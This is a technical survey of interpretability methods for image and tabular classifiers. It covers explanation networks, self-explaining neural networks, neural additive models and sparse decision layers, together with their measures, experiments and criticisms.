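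Lasso imitated the classifier very poorly, with logits wrong by 4.34 points on average, even though its agreement was only modestly lower than the XNN's. The make-up of the test set helps explain why the gap was so small. For each kind of room, the set held about 1,000 photographs of that room and 4,000 of others. An estimate that was always very low would leave the labels of nearly all the 4,000 unchanged, giving an agreement of roughly 80%. The figure would probably be higher, because any photographs of that room that the classifier had already misclassified would also keep their labels. Compared with that baseline, the XNN has a substantial lead over Lasso but still fails to reproduce a substantial share of the classifier's decisions.

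The Lasso results also show why Qi and colleagues built new features instead of selecting from the original ones. As they loosened the sparsity penalty on 30 randomly chosen bird species, the average test error fell from 3.70 with 8 of the original features to 1.84 with 68 and 1.03 with 232. Even the lowest of these was about six times the XNN's error with five features. For the rooms, 1,782 features still left an error of 1.31. The XNN needs its non-linear layers because the information behind a logit is spread thinly over the 4,096 features, and no small selection of them captures it.

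### What the five features respond to

Copying the logit is easy, so the argument for using the XNN instead of a plain network depends on the last two columns of the table, which measure whether the x-features are distinct and local. Both measures use heat maps that Qi and colleagues made with ExcitationBP. This method starts from one unit and passes its activation back through the layers to the pixels, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed to it.

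The overlap score measures how far the table of correlations between the heat maps of different x-features is from one in which every pair has a correlation of zero. The XNN scored 0.66, which is what five maps would get if each pair had a correlation of about 0.41. The plain network scored 0.98, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, so the XNN's improvement is moderate. The autoencoder that only reconstructs did slightly better than the XNN, which is unsurprising because it did not have to predict anything.

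Locality was harder to measure. CUB-2011 marks each of fifteen bird parts with a single point, so Qi and colleagues assigned every pixel inside the bird's bounding box to the nearest point and gave pixels less weight the farther away they were. Everything outside the box counted as a sixteenth region, the background. They then added up how much of a feature's heat map fell into each region and computed the entropy of the resulting shares $s_p$:

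$$H = -\sum_{p=1}^{16} s_p \log s_p$$

$H$ is 0 if a feature responds to a single part and $\ln 7$ if it responds equally to seven parts, so $e^H$ can serve as an effective number of regions. This number was 7.2 for the XNN and 13 for a single heat map of the classifier's own output.

Seven regions out of sixteen is a lot for a feature that is supposed to represent "red forehead". According to the retrospective, reviewers criticised this figure more than any other. The group responds that six of the fifteen parts lie on the head, so even a small blur spreads a heat map over several of them. The original layer also sets a limit. Qi and colleagues ran the same test on each of its 4,096 features and also got 7.2, so the XNN separates parts about as well as the individual features it compresses. On the room photographs, the measure barely distinguished the methods, which all scored between 15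 and 16 object types. A heat map that covers a bed can fall on pixels that the annotators labelled bed, blanket, pillow or sheet, and each label counts separately.

Qi and colleagues also used the heat maps in a masking test on 30 species. They blacked out every pixel with less than 5% of a map's highest value, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and gave the result to the classifier. The classifier recognised 88.0% of the complete photographs, 84.3% of those reduced to the regions highlighted by the five x-features, and 67.4% of those reduced to the regions highlighted by the single heat map of the output. At a threshold of 30%, the last two figures were 41.0% and 18.3%.

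This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the x-features capture what the classifier uses. Five heat maps cut off at the same threshold usually leave more of the picture visible than one does, and the classifier will recognise the bird more often when more of it is visible. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that five x-features locate the relevant regions better than a single heat map. A fair comparison would reveal the same number of pixels with both methods.

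A further problem with all three measures is that ExcitationBP was not always reliable, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* acknowledges. Other researchers had found that maps of this kind tend to follow strong edges in the picture, whether or not the classification depends on them. If an x-feature's map is misleading, so are its locality, its overlap with other maps, and the name that a person gives the feature after looking at the map. The group concluded that a credible account of a whole class first needs sound explanations of single images, and spent the next few years on better heat maps. Only the faithfulness results are unaffected, because they don't involve heat maps.

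### Attaching the module to an earlier layer

Qi and colleagues note that an XNN can in principle explain any layer, but that a layer near the output is easier to imitate with few features. The first fully connected layer of VGG19 is near the output. The layers before it have already done most of the processing needed to recognise the bird, and the XNN describes only the processing that remains.

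A convolutional layer would be more informative because its values still belong to particular places in the picture, and the researchers hoped that features built from them would cover fewer parts of the bird. They tried this for the later version of their paper, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, but the results were poor. One likely reason is the size of the task, since the last convolutional stage of VGG19 normally outputs about 25,000 values and the same pattern appears as a different value in every position. Hoarau and colleagues mention another difficulty, that features in intermediate layers rarely match ideas such as "pointy ears" or "vertical pupils", even in tasks where those would be useful.

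### Gulls and cells

Automatic measures can compare thousands of settings, but they cannot show whether people learn anything from an x-feature. For the journal version, Qi and colleagues ran a user study with 30 participants and a follow-up with 14 more. The study used seven x-features. Participants had to group pictures of either microscopic cells or several very similar kinds of gull. Some saw the heat maps of the x-features, some a single heat map, and some only the pictures.

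The score was purity, the share of all pictures that participants placed correctly. A picture counts as correctly placed if it belongs to the most common class in its group. Its class is the one the network predicted, even if that prediction was wrong, so purity measures how well people could recover the network's sorting.

| What participants saw | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps of the x-features | 72% | 79% |
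| One heat map | 62% | 69.6% |
| Pictures only | 56% | 75% |

Compared with no explanation, the x-features raised purity by 16 percentage points for the gulls, which the retrospective describes as significant, and by 4 points for the cells. The single heat map seems to have helped with the gulls and hurt with the cells, but with so few participants it is hard to know whether either effect would appear again.

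The retrospective attributes the result for cells to the ease of the task. The pictures showed four categories of breast cancer cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without training in biology. After a short learning period, people sorted them almost as well as the network, so an explanation could add little. The gulls were difficult enough to leave room for improvement. This account is plausible, but it also means the evidence for x-features as a teaching aid comes from one set of birds. The group warns that studies on a small part of a dataset can look cherry-picked, and recommends following them with larger ones, as in drug trials.

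Scoring participants against the network's predictions was the right choice for a study of explanations, but it cannot fully separate learning about the network from learning about the birds. When a network classifies gulls accurately, its groups are nearly the same as the true species. A participant who had a good eye for birds, or who used the heat maps to learn how the gulls differ, would therefore score higher without understanding anything about the network. The retrospective raises this concern about user studies in general and suggests asking people to predict what several networks of different quality will do, including their mistakes.

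The same group later ran a study closer to this idea, though with a different kind of explanation. They covered parts of a photograph and asked people how the classifier would respond. With no explanation, participants were right 57% of the time. Ordinary heat maps did not help. Diagrams that showed several alternative sets of image regions, each sufficient for a confident classification, raised the figure to 86%. These diagrams had not helped until the group added arrows pointing to similar images. A poor result in this kind of study, including one on x-features, may therefore be due more to how the explanation is displayed than to the explanation itself.

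The researchers also advise against asking people whether an explanation makes them trust a network. In many of their studies, simple heat maps raised people's trust but did not help them predict the network's output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

### Later methods

An XNN's features are whatever training produces, but most later methods for trained networks tie the features to something more definite. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)* (2019) describes an "explainer" network that works on the middle layers of an image classifier, where the XNN did badly. It splits a layer's feature maps into new maps, each responding to one part of an object, such as an animal's head. Like the XNN, the explainer must be able to rebuild the original features, which keeps it from discarding what the classifier uses. The new maps preserve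 positions in the image, so the explainer doesn't have to compress a whole layer into five numbers.

*Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2019) keeps the short sum and explains a trained classifier with an additive model over visual concepts. The main problem it addresses is "biased interpretation", in which an additive model trained only to match the classifier's output may use a few sufficient concepts and give no weight to others on which the classifier also relies. This is a milder form of the XNN's degenerate solution, with a concept in place of the copied logit. The remedy is similar, adding terms called prior losses to the training to guide how the model distributes its contributions.

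In *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023) restrict the values that features can take. They use vector quantization, which replaces each vector of activations with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. Each class has its own codebook. Details that the entries cannot express are lost, and what remains should be the part of the input that the classifier relied on for that class. The researchers tested the method on images and sound, and participants in their user studies found its interpretations easier to understand than those of several other methods. Given the Oregon State group's experience with trust, ease of understanding is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct.

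*Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a large pretrained image network and describes them in text. It then writes the network's representation of a picture as a weighted sum of the vectors that stand for these descriptions, and a class prediction can be based on the concepts in the sum. Because the features come with names, people don't have to study heat maps to interpret them. However, a pattern that nobody has a description for cannot appear in the explanation under its own name, which is the restriction Qi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

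The simplest recent approach trains no new network. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) starts from ordinary classifiers that end in average pooling and a linear decision layer. In these classifiers, averaging the grid cells and then multiplying by the weights gives the same logit as multiplying each cell by the weights and then averaging. One can therefore regard the weights of a class as a pattern, or prototype, that the network compares with every cell of the grid.

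These built-in prototypes describe their classes badly. On CUB-2011, the average cosine between a species' weights and the feature vectors of its photographs was 0.51, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Training only requires the weights for goldfinches to separate them from the other classes, and a direction that does this doesn't have to point towards a typical goldfinch.

Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore replace the weights with cluster centres, following a 2024 method called KMEx. For each class, the k-means algorithm divides the feature vectors of the training photographs into a fixed number of clusters. It repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. A new photograph gets the class of the centre nearest its feature vector. With one centre per species, the average cosine rises to 0.93, and with five it is 0.87.

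They also apply k-means to individual grid cells. Each cell of a new photograph is matched to its nearest prototype, and the photograph gets the class with the most cells. A reader can see which part of the bird matched which prototype on a map, along with the training patches closest to each prototype. One variant uses only the output of the network's last block of layers, and another combines the last three blocks, which preserve more detail. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. STL10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and ProtoPNet is an established design that learns its prototypes during training.

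| Classifier | STL10 | CUB-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Nearest cluster centre (KMEx) | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Grid cells, last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Grid cells, last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Using the cluster centres lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, with no further training of the network. Including earlier layers lowers it much more, by 26 points on the bird data, which is consistent with the finding that the XNN also works less well on convolutional layers. Near the output, the classes are already so well separated that almost any reasonable summary will keep them apart.

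Boubekki and Clemmensen report how often each of these classifiers is correct but not, as was done for the XNN, how often it agrees with the original network. Two classifiers with accuracies of 79.1% and 78.6% can give different answers for many photographs. The accuracies therefore show that the cluster centres make a good substitute, but they don't measure how faithfully the classifiers explain the original ResNet34.

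The set of prototypes is also large. The grid-cell versions use ten for each bird species, or 2,000 in total, while the last layer of a ResNet34 has 512 features. Each prototype belongs to one species, so the explanation can show that a photograph resembles typical goldfinches but not that goldfinches share their yellow plumage with another bird. Boubekki and Clemmensen note that the k-means algorithm scales poorly to large datasets, although their first results suggest that a subset of the training images may be enough.

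## Additive networks with input-dependent weights or learned curves

Each x-feature in an XNN has a fixed weight, so everything non-linear happens inside the features. Some additive networks instead compute new weights for every input, and others replace each weight with a learned curve. Both changes make the sum more flexible but give the reader more to check.

### Weights that change with the input

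The self-explaining neural network (SENN) is the best-known design with input-dependent weights. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from linear regression, which people can interpret because its inputs are meaningful measurements and each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect. It then uses a neural network to set the coefficients for each example.

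A concept encoder turns the input $x$ into a few numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)$, which they call concepts and which serve as the features. A second network, the parametrizer, receives the same input and produces a weight $\theta_i(x)$ for each concept and class. An aggregator, normally a plain sum, adds up the products:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Each product is a contribution, as in a network with fixed weights, but the weight applies only to this input.

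Without further restrictions, the parametrizer could determine the classification by itself. Suppose two photographs show the same bird, one against leaves and the other at a feeder. The concept encoder produces the same activations for both, but the parametrizer has learned to change the weights when a feeder is present.

| | Activation | Weight, leaves | Contribution, leaves | Weight, feeder | Contribution, feeder |
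|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow plumage | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −3 |
| Black cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | | | 7 | | −2 |

The feeder lowered the score but does not appear in the sum, so the second explanation wrongly counts yellow plumage against the species. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that a model with unconstrained weights is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

### Keeping the weights steady

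They therefore require that the weights change only as far as the concepts do. For every input $x_0$ there must be a constant $L$ such that all inputs $x$ close to $x_0$ satisfy

$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \le L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

If two nearby inputs have identical concepts, the right-hand side is zero and the weights must be identical too. The constant may differ between regions, so the network can still behave very differently on distant inputs.

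This condition is hard to enforce directly, so they add a penalty to the training loss. If the weights were constant, the slope of the score with respect to the pixels would come entirely from the concepts, and would equal $\sum_i \theta_i \nabla_x h_i$. The penalty measures how far the real slope departs from this:

$$L_\theta = \Big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, \nabla_x h_i(x) \Big\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert$$

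The second form follows from the product rule and contains only the effect of changing weights. If someone gradually replaced the leaves with the feeder while the concepts stayed the same, the entire 9-point drop would come from this term. If the penalty were zero at every step, the drop could not occur.

However, the penalty is weaker than the original condition because changes in different weights can cancel. For example, if the plumage activation is 3 and the cap activation is 1, raising the plumage weight from 2 to 3 and lowering the cap weight from 1 to −2 changes the contributions from 6 and 1 to 9 and −2. The logit is still 7, and the penalty can stay at zero throughout.

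Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also want the concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity), overlap little (diversity) and have a meaning that people can grasp (grounding). For fidelity, a decoder has to rebuild the input from the concepts. For diversity, a sparsity penalty keeps few concepts active at once. For grounding, people look at the examples that activate each concept most after training. The complete loss is the sum of the classification loss, the concept penalties and the stability penalty times a constant $\lambda$.

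### The original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learned concepts only for two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (ten kinds of objects and animals). For MNIST they used "a handful" of concepts. For tabular data, such as the standard UCI benchmarks, they skipped the concept encoder and used the inputs themselves as concepts.

On MNIST, test accuracy was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On CIFAR10 it was 78.56%, which they consider on par with regularised models of the same size. The third main test, COMPAS, was to predict the reoffending risk scores that a company's software assigned to defendants in the United States. SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

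To measure stability, they searched near an input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the concepts. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining finished models, and than several kinds of heat map. The search was more thorough for SENN because it could follow the network's gradients, whereas for LIME it was limited to 40 trials. A longer search could only have made LIME look less stable, so this difference does not favour SENN.

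A stronger penalty generally made explanations more stable and predictions less accurate, although a moderate one often improved accuracy. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in the race variable. The network trained with the penalty gave them more consistent explanations than the one trained without it.

The learned concepts were less clear. One MNIST concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly found in sevens, and another represented stylised twos. The CIFAR10 concepts mainly captured dominant colours and patterns. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation pointed to the blue background, which is useful for diagnosing the error, although a colour is a crude concept.

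### Driving scenes and mobile networks

SENN was hard to use on larger photographs because its decoder needs many parameters and its stability penalty requires the slope of every concept with respect to every pixel. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) introduces a modified version, M-SENN, that replaces the decoder with a smaller network and measures the slopes from an intermediate layer. In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) found SENN's concepts hard to interpret in driving scenes and added contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples.

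One added loss encourages photographs with the same label to have similar concept activations. The other compares each photograph with a copy in which white noise covers everything outside the detected objects. It encourages each concept to have similar activations on both versions, and different concepts to be uncorrelated.

Sawada and Nakamura trained C-SENN on 16,802 driving scenes to predict which of four actions were possible: going forward, stopping, turning right or turning left. They gave it 21 concepts, to match the data's 21 concept labels, but did not train it on those labels. C-SENN's mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.618. M-SENN scored 0.539, and a concept bottleneck model that used the labels scored 0.610. An ordinary network scored 0.367, low enough that it may have been a poor baseline.

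The evidence that C-SENN's concepts are easier to interpret consists mainly of heat maps, which covered smaller areas than M-SENN's. One concept responded to traffic signals and others to the right-hand sides of objects, but many still covered several objects at once. The concepts correlated little with the human labels. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that studying the concepts might lead to new insights, but the correlation would also be low if the concepts had no meaning that people could put into words.

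Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, avoided the problem by using readable inputs directly as SENN's concepts instead of learning them. In their simulation, three mobile devices repeatedly choose whether to connect to or disconnect from one of three base stations. Each device's network receives 13 inputs, such as signal strength and the load on each station. They trained it to maximise connection quality with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions bring.

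Over 15 test runs, SENN's average return was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary deep network and 1.428 for the best heuristic in use. Both networks' returns varied by 0.2 or more between runs, so the two networks performed about equally well. Raising $\lambda$ lowered the returns.

SENN's weights explain only one decision at a time, so Nowosadko and colleagues also looked for typical patterns. For each input they computed a "sway score", its contribution to the chosen action minus its largest contribution to any other action. They grouped decisions with similar scores. Sway scores resemble a comparison of two classes by their differences, except that the rival action may change from one input to the next, so the scores need not add up to the chosen action's lead over the runner-up. For one action, most inputs had almost no influence in one cluster, which the researchers attributed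 to weak cluster structure.

### Criticism of the weights and concepts

One NIPS reviewer (2018) rated the SENN paper below the acceptance threshold, though the conference accepted it. The reviewer argued that computing the weights with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the stability penalty makes the model readable only in a small region around each input. The first objection is hard to answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave the parametrizer a more complex architecture than the concept encoder in every SENN experiment, so much of the computation happened in the part that the explanation does not describe. Nowosadko and colleagues likewise concede that the parametrizer's opacity leaves some uncertainty. Their clusters partly address the second objection by summarising many decisions, but don't explain how the weights arise. *Q-SENN* removes the parametrizer and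 uses constant weights.

Another criticism is that stable weights do not guarantee stable explanations. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that altered its concepts but not the predicted digit. They could make the concepts of a nine resemble those of a two while the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were often closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of two unaltered images of the same digit were to each other.

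SENN's stability measure cannot detect this. It divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a large jump in the concepts makes the weights look more stable. Fixed weights do not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in PrototypeDL, which compares an image with learned examples and then applies fixed weights. They propose training the concept encoder on altered images, or requiring its output to change only gradually with the input. Their attack used deliberately chosen changes, so it does not show how often ordinary noise would have this effect, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had defined stability by the worst case.

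Tests of what the concepts mean have had mixed results. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compares five concepts from a SENN trained on MNIST with four defined by people: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Three of the SENN concepts corresponded to loops, vertical lines (with a correlation of 0.71) and horizontal lines, respectively. The other two matched none of the four well, although they could represent something not on the list.

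Four graduate students were more critical in their reproduction project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They write in their code summary that SENN rarely generates good explanations and that enforcing stability lowers performance more than the original paper reported. They proposed changes to address these weaknesses. Ji and colleagues note that later work within the SENN framework departs from its gradient constraint, which was the main protection against weights that hide the decision.

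### Projections and curves

A curve is another way to make a short sum more flexible. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, developed their xNN at the bank Wells Fargo for tables of numerical data. It computes

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k\, g_k\big(\beta_k^{\top} x\big)$$

Each learned feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\beta_k^{\top} x$. A small separate network maps this number to another, so a reader can plot the mapping as a curve $g_k$. The last layer multiplies each curve by a weight $\gamma_k$ and adds the results to a constant $\mu$. Statisticians call this an additive index model. With enough curves, it can approximate any function of the inputs, but a model with many curves is hard to read. Sparsity penalties on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore remove unnecessary inputs and curves.

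To understand a term, a reader needs both its projection and its curve. Suppose a lending model has the projection 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt, with both inputs standardized, and a curve that is flat below zero and rises with a slope of 1 above it. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 has a projection of 0.5, so slightly more income raises the score. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1 has a projection of −0.2, so slightly more income has no effect, even though the coefficient on income is still 0.8. The coefficient's sign alone doesn't give the direction of the effect either, because reversing the signs of both coefficients and mirroring the curve would leave the model unchanged.

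Vaughan and colleagues tested the design on simulated data, where they knew the true formula. In the simplest test, the output was the sum of a linear, a quadratic and a cubic function, each of a different input, and two further inputs were pure noise. An xNN with five curves recovered the three functions and set the other two curves to zero.

The next formula included the product of two inputs, $x_3$ and $x_4$, multiplied by 0.5. Its other terms were one linear input, two squared inputs and noise. A sum of curves can represent the product through the identity

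$$0.5\,x_3x_4 = 0.125\,(x_3 + x_4)^2 - 0.125\,(x_3 - x_4)^2$$

If both inputs are 0.8, the first square contributes 0.32 and the second contributes 0. If one is 0.8 and the other is −0.8, the contributions are 0 and −0.32. The trained network learned this solution, with one quadratic curve for the sum of the inputs and another for their difference. It used five of its 20 available curves, and its mean squared error was 0.0028, close to the unavoidable error of 0.0025 due to noise.

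Vaughan and colleagues also plot the effect of each input with all the others set to zero. The plots for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are flat because their product is zero when either input is zero. Someone who looked only at these plots would conclude that neither input mattered. To find the product, the reader has to notice that two curves have nearly opposite shapes and that their projections differ in one sign.

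In the last test the true formula was $e^{x_1}\sin(x_2)$, which is not an additive index model. The xNN approximated it with two curves, one applied to $0.46x_1 + 0.34x_2$ and the other to $-0.43x_1 + 0.33x_2$. Its error was 0.0122, against a minimum of 0.01. The plots accurately describe the network's calculation, but the original formula is not recognisable in them. Vaughan and colleagues accept this and distinguish explaining a model from recovering the process behind the data. They suggest that an xNN could also imitate another trained model, as XNN does, but leave testing its accuracy in that role to later work.

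### One curve for each given input

The neural additive model (NAM) has curves but no learned projections. In the version by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, a separate network handles each given input, such as age or income, and the model adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i} g_i(x_i)$$

If two patients have the same age, age contributes the same amount to both scores, whatever else differs between them. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so each contribution is measured from an average baseline. They also draw the curves of several separately trained models on one graph and shade the regions with more data, which shows readers where the models disagree and where training data is sparse.

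Treating each input separately reduced accuracy only slightly in some tests. For predicting deaths in intensive care, NAM scored 0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network and 0.791 for logistic regression. For Californian house prices, however, its typical error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the unrestricted network. One likely reason is that NAM can't combine longitude and latitude to tell whether a house is near a city. Its curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it adds the same amount at every latitude, even far from either city.

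*Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes an extension of older additive models that adds terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. These terms show interactions more directly than xNN's pairs of curves, but 50 inputs have 1,225 possible pairs. *CoxSE* (2026) combines NAM with SENN for survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death.

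Agarwal and colleagues point out that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are. A curve for one pixel's brightness would be an exact but useless description, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in another.

### What a reader has to inspect

| Design | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Each feature's contribution | One table of weights |
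| SENN | Each concept's contribution and its current weight | Weights from many inputs |
| xNN | One point on each curve | Each curve together with its projection |
| NAM | One point on each curve | One curve per input |

Fixed weights take the least work to understand, because a reader can study the table of weights once and apply it to every image. C-SENN produces 84 weights for each driving scene, one for each pairing of its 21 concepts with the four actions, and they may change with the next scene. Even a large sample of them cannot show which weights the parametrizer would produce for an unfamiliar input.

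Curves take longer to read than single weights, but they stay the same for every input. In xNN and NAM, they also cover the whole calculation from the inputs to the score, whereas SENN and image classifiers with fixed weights compute their features in layers that nobody can read. This advantage requires inputs with a clear meaning. Photographs do not provide such inputs, so an additive image classifier has to learn its features. SENN then adds a second unreadable network to compute its changing weights.

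## Selecting a few features and a few weights per class

A designer can keep the weights constant across images and set most of them to zero, instead of computing new weights for every image. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) does this to trained networks by refitting only the decision layer and leaving the learned features unchanged. The method is meant to help designers debug a classifier by finding unintended behaviour, not to describe everything the classifier does.

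### The elastic net and its path

To fit the new layer, Wong and colleagues standardise the features and minimise

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_{c,j}|w_{cj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,j} w_{cj}^2\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the elastic net penalty. The absolute values push weights to exactly zero, and the squares affect how weight is divided among overlapping features. With the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.99$, the squares have only a small coefficient.

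Suppose again that a network has learned the black cap twice and needs a total weight of 1 for it. Weights of 1 and 0 have the same sum of absolute values as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so a penalty on absolute values alone is the same for both. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the elastic net penalizes the equal split less. Strongly correlated features therefore tend to enter the layer together. A reader then sees both copies instead of only the one the algorithm happened to keep, but if a class may use only five features, the copies take up two of them.

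The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, determines how many weights stay nonzero. Wong and colleagues start at the value where every weight is zero and only the biases remain. They then lower $\lambda$ by about 7% at a time, over 100 steps, to a thousandth of its starting value. Each solution is the starting point for the next, which saves time because neighbouring solutions are similar. The series of solutions is called the regularization path, and a designer can pick any point on it. The order in which features appear along the path also gives a rough ranking of their usefulness. In the examples Wong and colleagues plot, the early features seem to match the object better than the late ones.

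### The solver

Ordinary training methods handle this penalty badly because the absolute value has a kink at zero. A weight that should be zero keeps jumping from one side of the kink to the other unless the steps become very small. The solver glm-saga, which Wong and colleagues built for the purpose, deals with the penalty separately. After each step on the classification loss, it shrinks every weight:

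$$w \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - \lambda_1,\, 0)}{1+\lambda_2}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the step size times $\lambda\alpha$, and $\lambda_2$ is the step size times $\lambda(1-\alpha)$. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ is negligible, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.290 and a weight of 0.006 becomes exactly zero.

The rest of the method reduces noise. A small batch of images gives only a rough estimate of the best direction for the whole training set, so the solver stores the most recent gradient of every image. For each batch, it subtracts the old gradients of those images from the new ones and adds the average of all the stored gradients. As the weights settle, the old and new gradients become nearly equal, so the noise cancels and the step size can stay fixed.

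For each ImageNet photograph, the solver needs to store only 1,000 numbers, the prediction errors for each class, instead of a full gradient of about two million numbers, one for each weight. It can compute the gradient from the errors because the gradient of a linear layer is the error for each class multiplied by the image's features, and the features never change.

Wong and colleagues timed glm-saga against glmnet, a standard package, on 2,048 features from CIFAR10 images. For 1,000 images, glmnet took 2 minutes and glm-saga took 9. For 50,000 images, glmnet took nearly 13 hours and glm-saga took 33 minutes. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since glmnet ran on an ordinary processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, but glmnet can't easily use a graphics card because it adjusts weights one after another. A full path for ImageNet took glm-saga about six hours. *Learning Concept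 Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still uses glm-saga to fit its last layer, with the same $\alpha$ and with $\lambda$ tuned to reach a target number of weights.

### How much a few features cover

Wong and colleagues chose from each path the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out training data was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a layer with 20 to 30 features per class met this condition. They then tested each layer with only its highest-weighted features (ten per class for images and five for text), and again with only the others. The second row of the table is a network trained on images altered to mislead it. The third is a text classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative, so guessing would give 50%.

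| Test accuracy | Dense, all | Dense, top features | Dense, the rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top features | Sparse, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The dense sentiment classifier loses almost no accuracy without its five highest-weighted features and is close to guessing with only those five. Listing them would therefore describe a part of the layer that hardly matters. In the sparse layer, such a list accounts for all of the accuracy. The adversarially trained network is harder to explain this way, because even its sparse layer loses 14 points when limited to ten features per class.

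*CI-CBM* (2026), a concept bottleneck model that learns new classes over time, shows the same contrast in a single decision. Without the sparsity penalty, the model still classified the image correctly, but each of its top concepts contributed little, and the many remaining concepts together outweighed them.

### What people could predict

Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparsity helps people predict a network's behavior. They showed online workers five features that a layer used for one unnamed ImageNet class. Each feature appeared as an image generated to activate it strongly, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers then saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the patterns in these images. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class.

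All three photographs were somewhat plausible. One came from between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the network's probabilities for the class, one from between the 98th and 99th, and one from the top hundredth of a percent. Each layer had 1,000 such tasks covering 100 classes, and the researchers combined the votes of up to five workers per task.

Workers found the right photograph 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, which is hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the photograph the network scored highest showed a different kind of object, the sparse layer still led by 57.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that workers were following the network's patterns and not just recognising the object.

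However, the sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class, and the dense layer used many more. For each layer, workers saw five features chosen at random from those with substantial weights. The result therefore doesn't test a complete explanation made of five features, and it partly repeats the table's finding that a handful of features represents a sparse layer better than a dense one. The study also used the adversarially trained network, whose features produce clearer artificial images than a standard network's, so workers might have found either layer of a standard network harder to predict.

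### Finding faults

The debugging experiments began with Toxic-BERT, a classifier built on the language model BERT that flags toxic comments. Researchers already knew that it treated mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. For each feature, Wong and colleagues collected the words that activated it most. In the sparse layer, 27% of the words collected for the main toxicity features referred to identities such as nationalities, religions and sexual orientations. In the dense layer, only 7.5% of the words for the ten highest-weighted features did, so someone inspecting that layer could easily have missed the problem.

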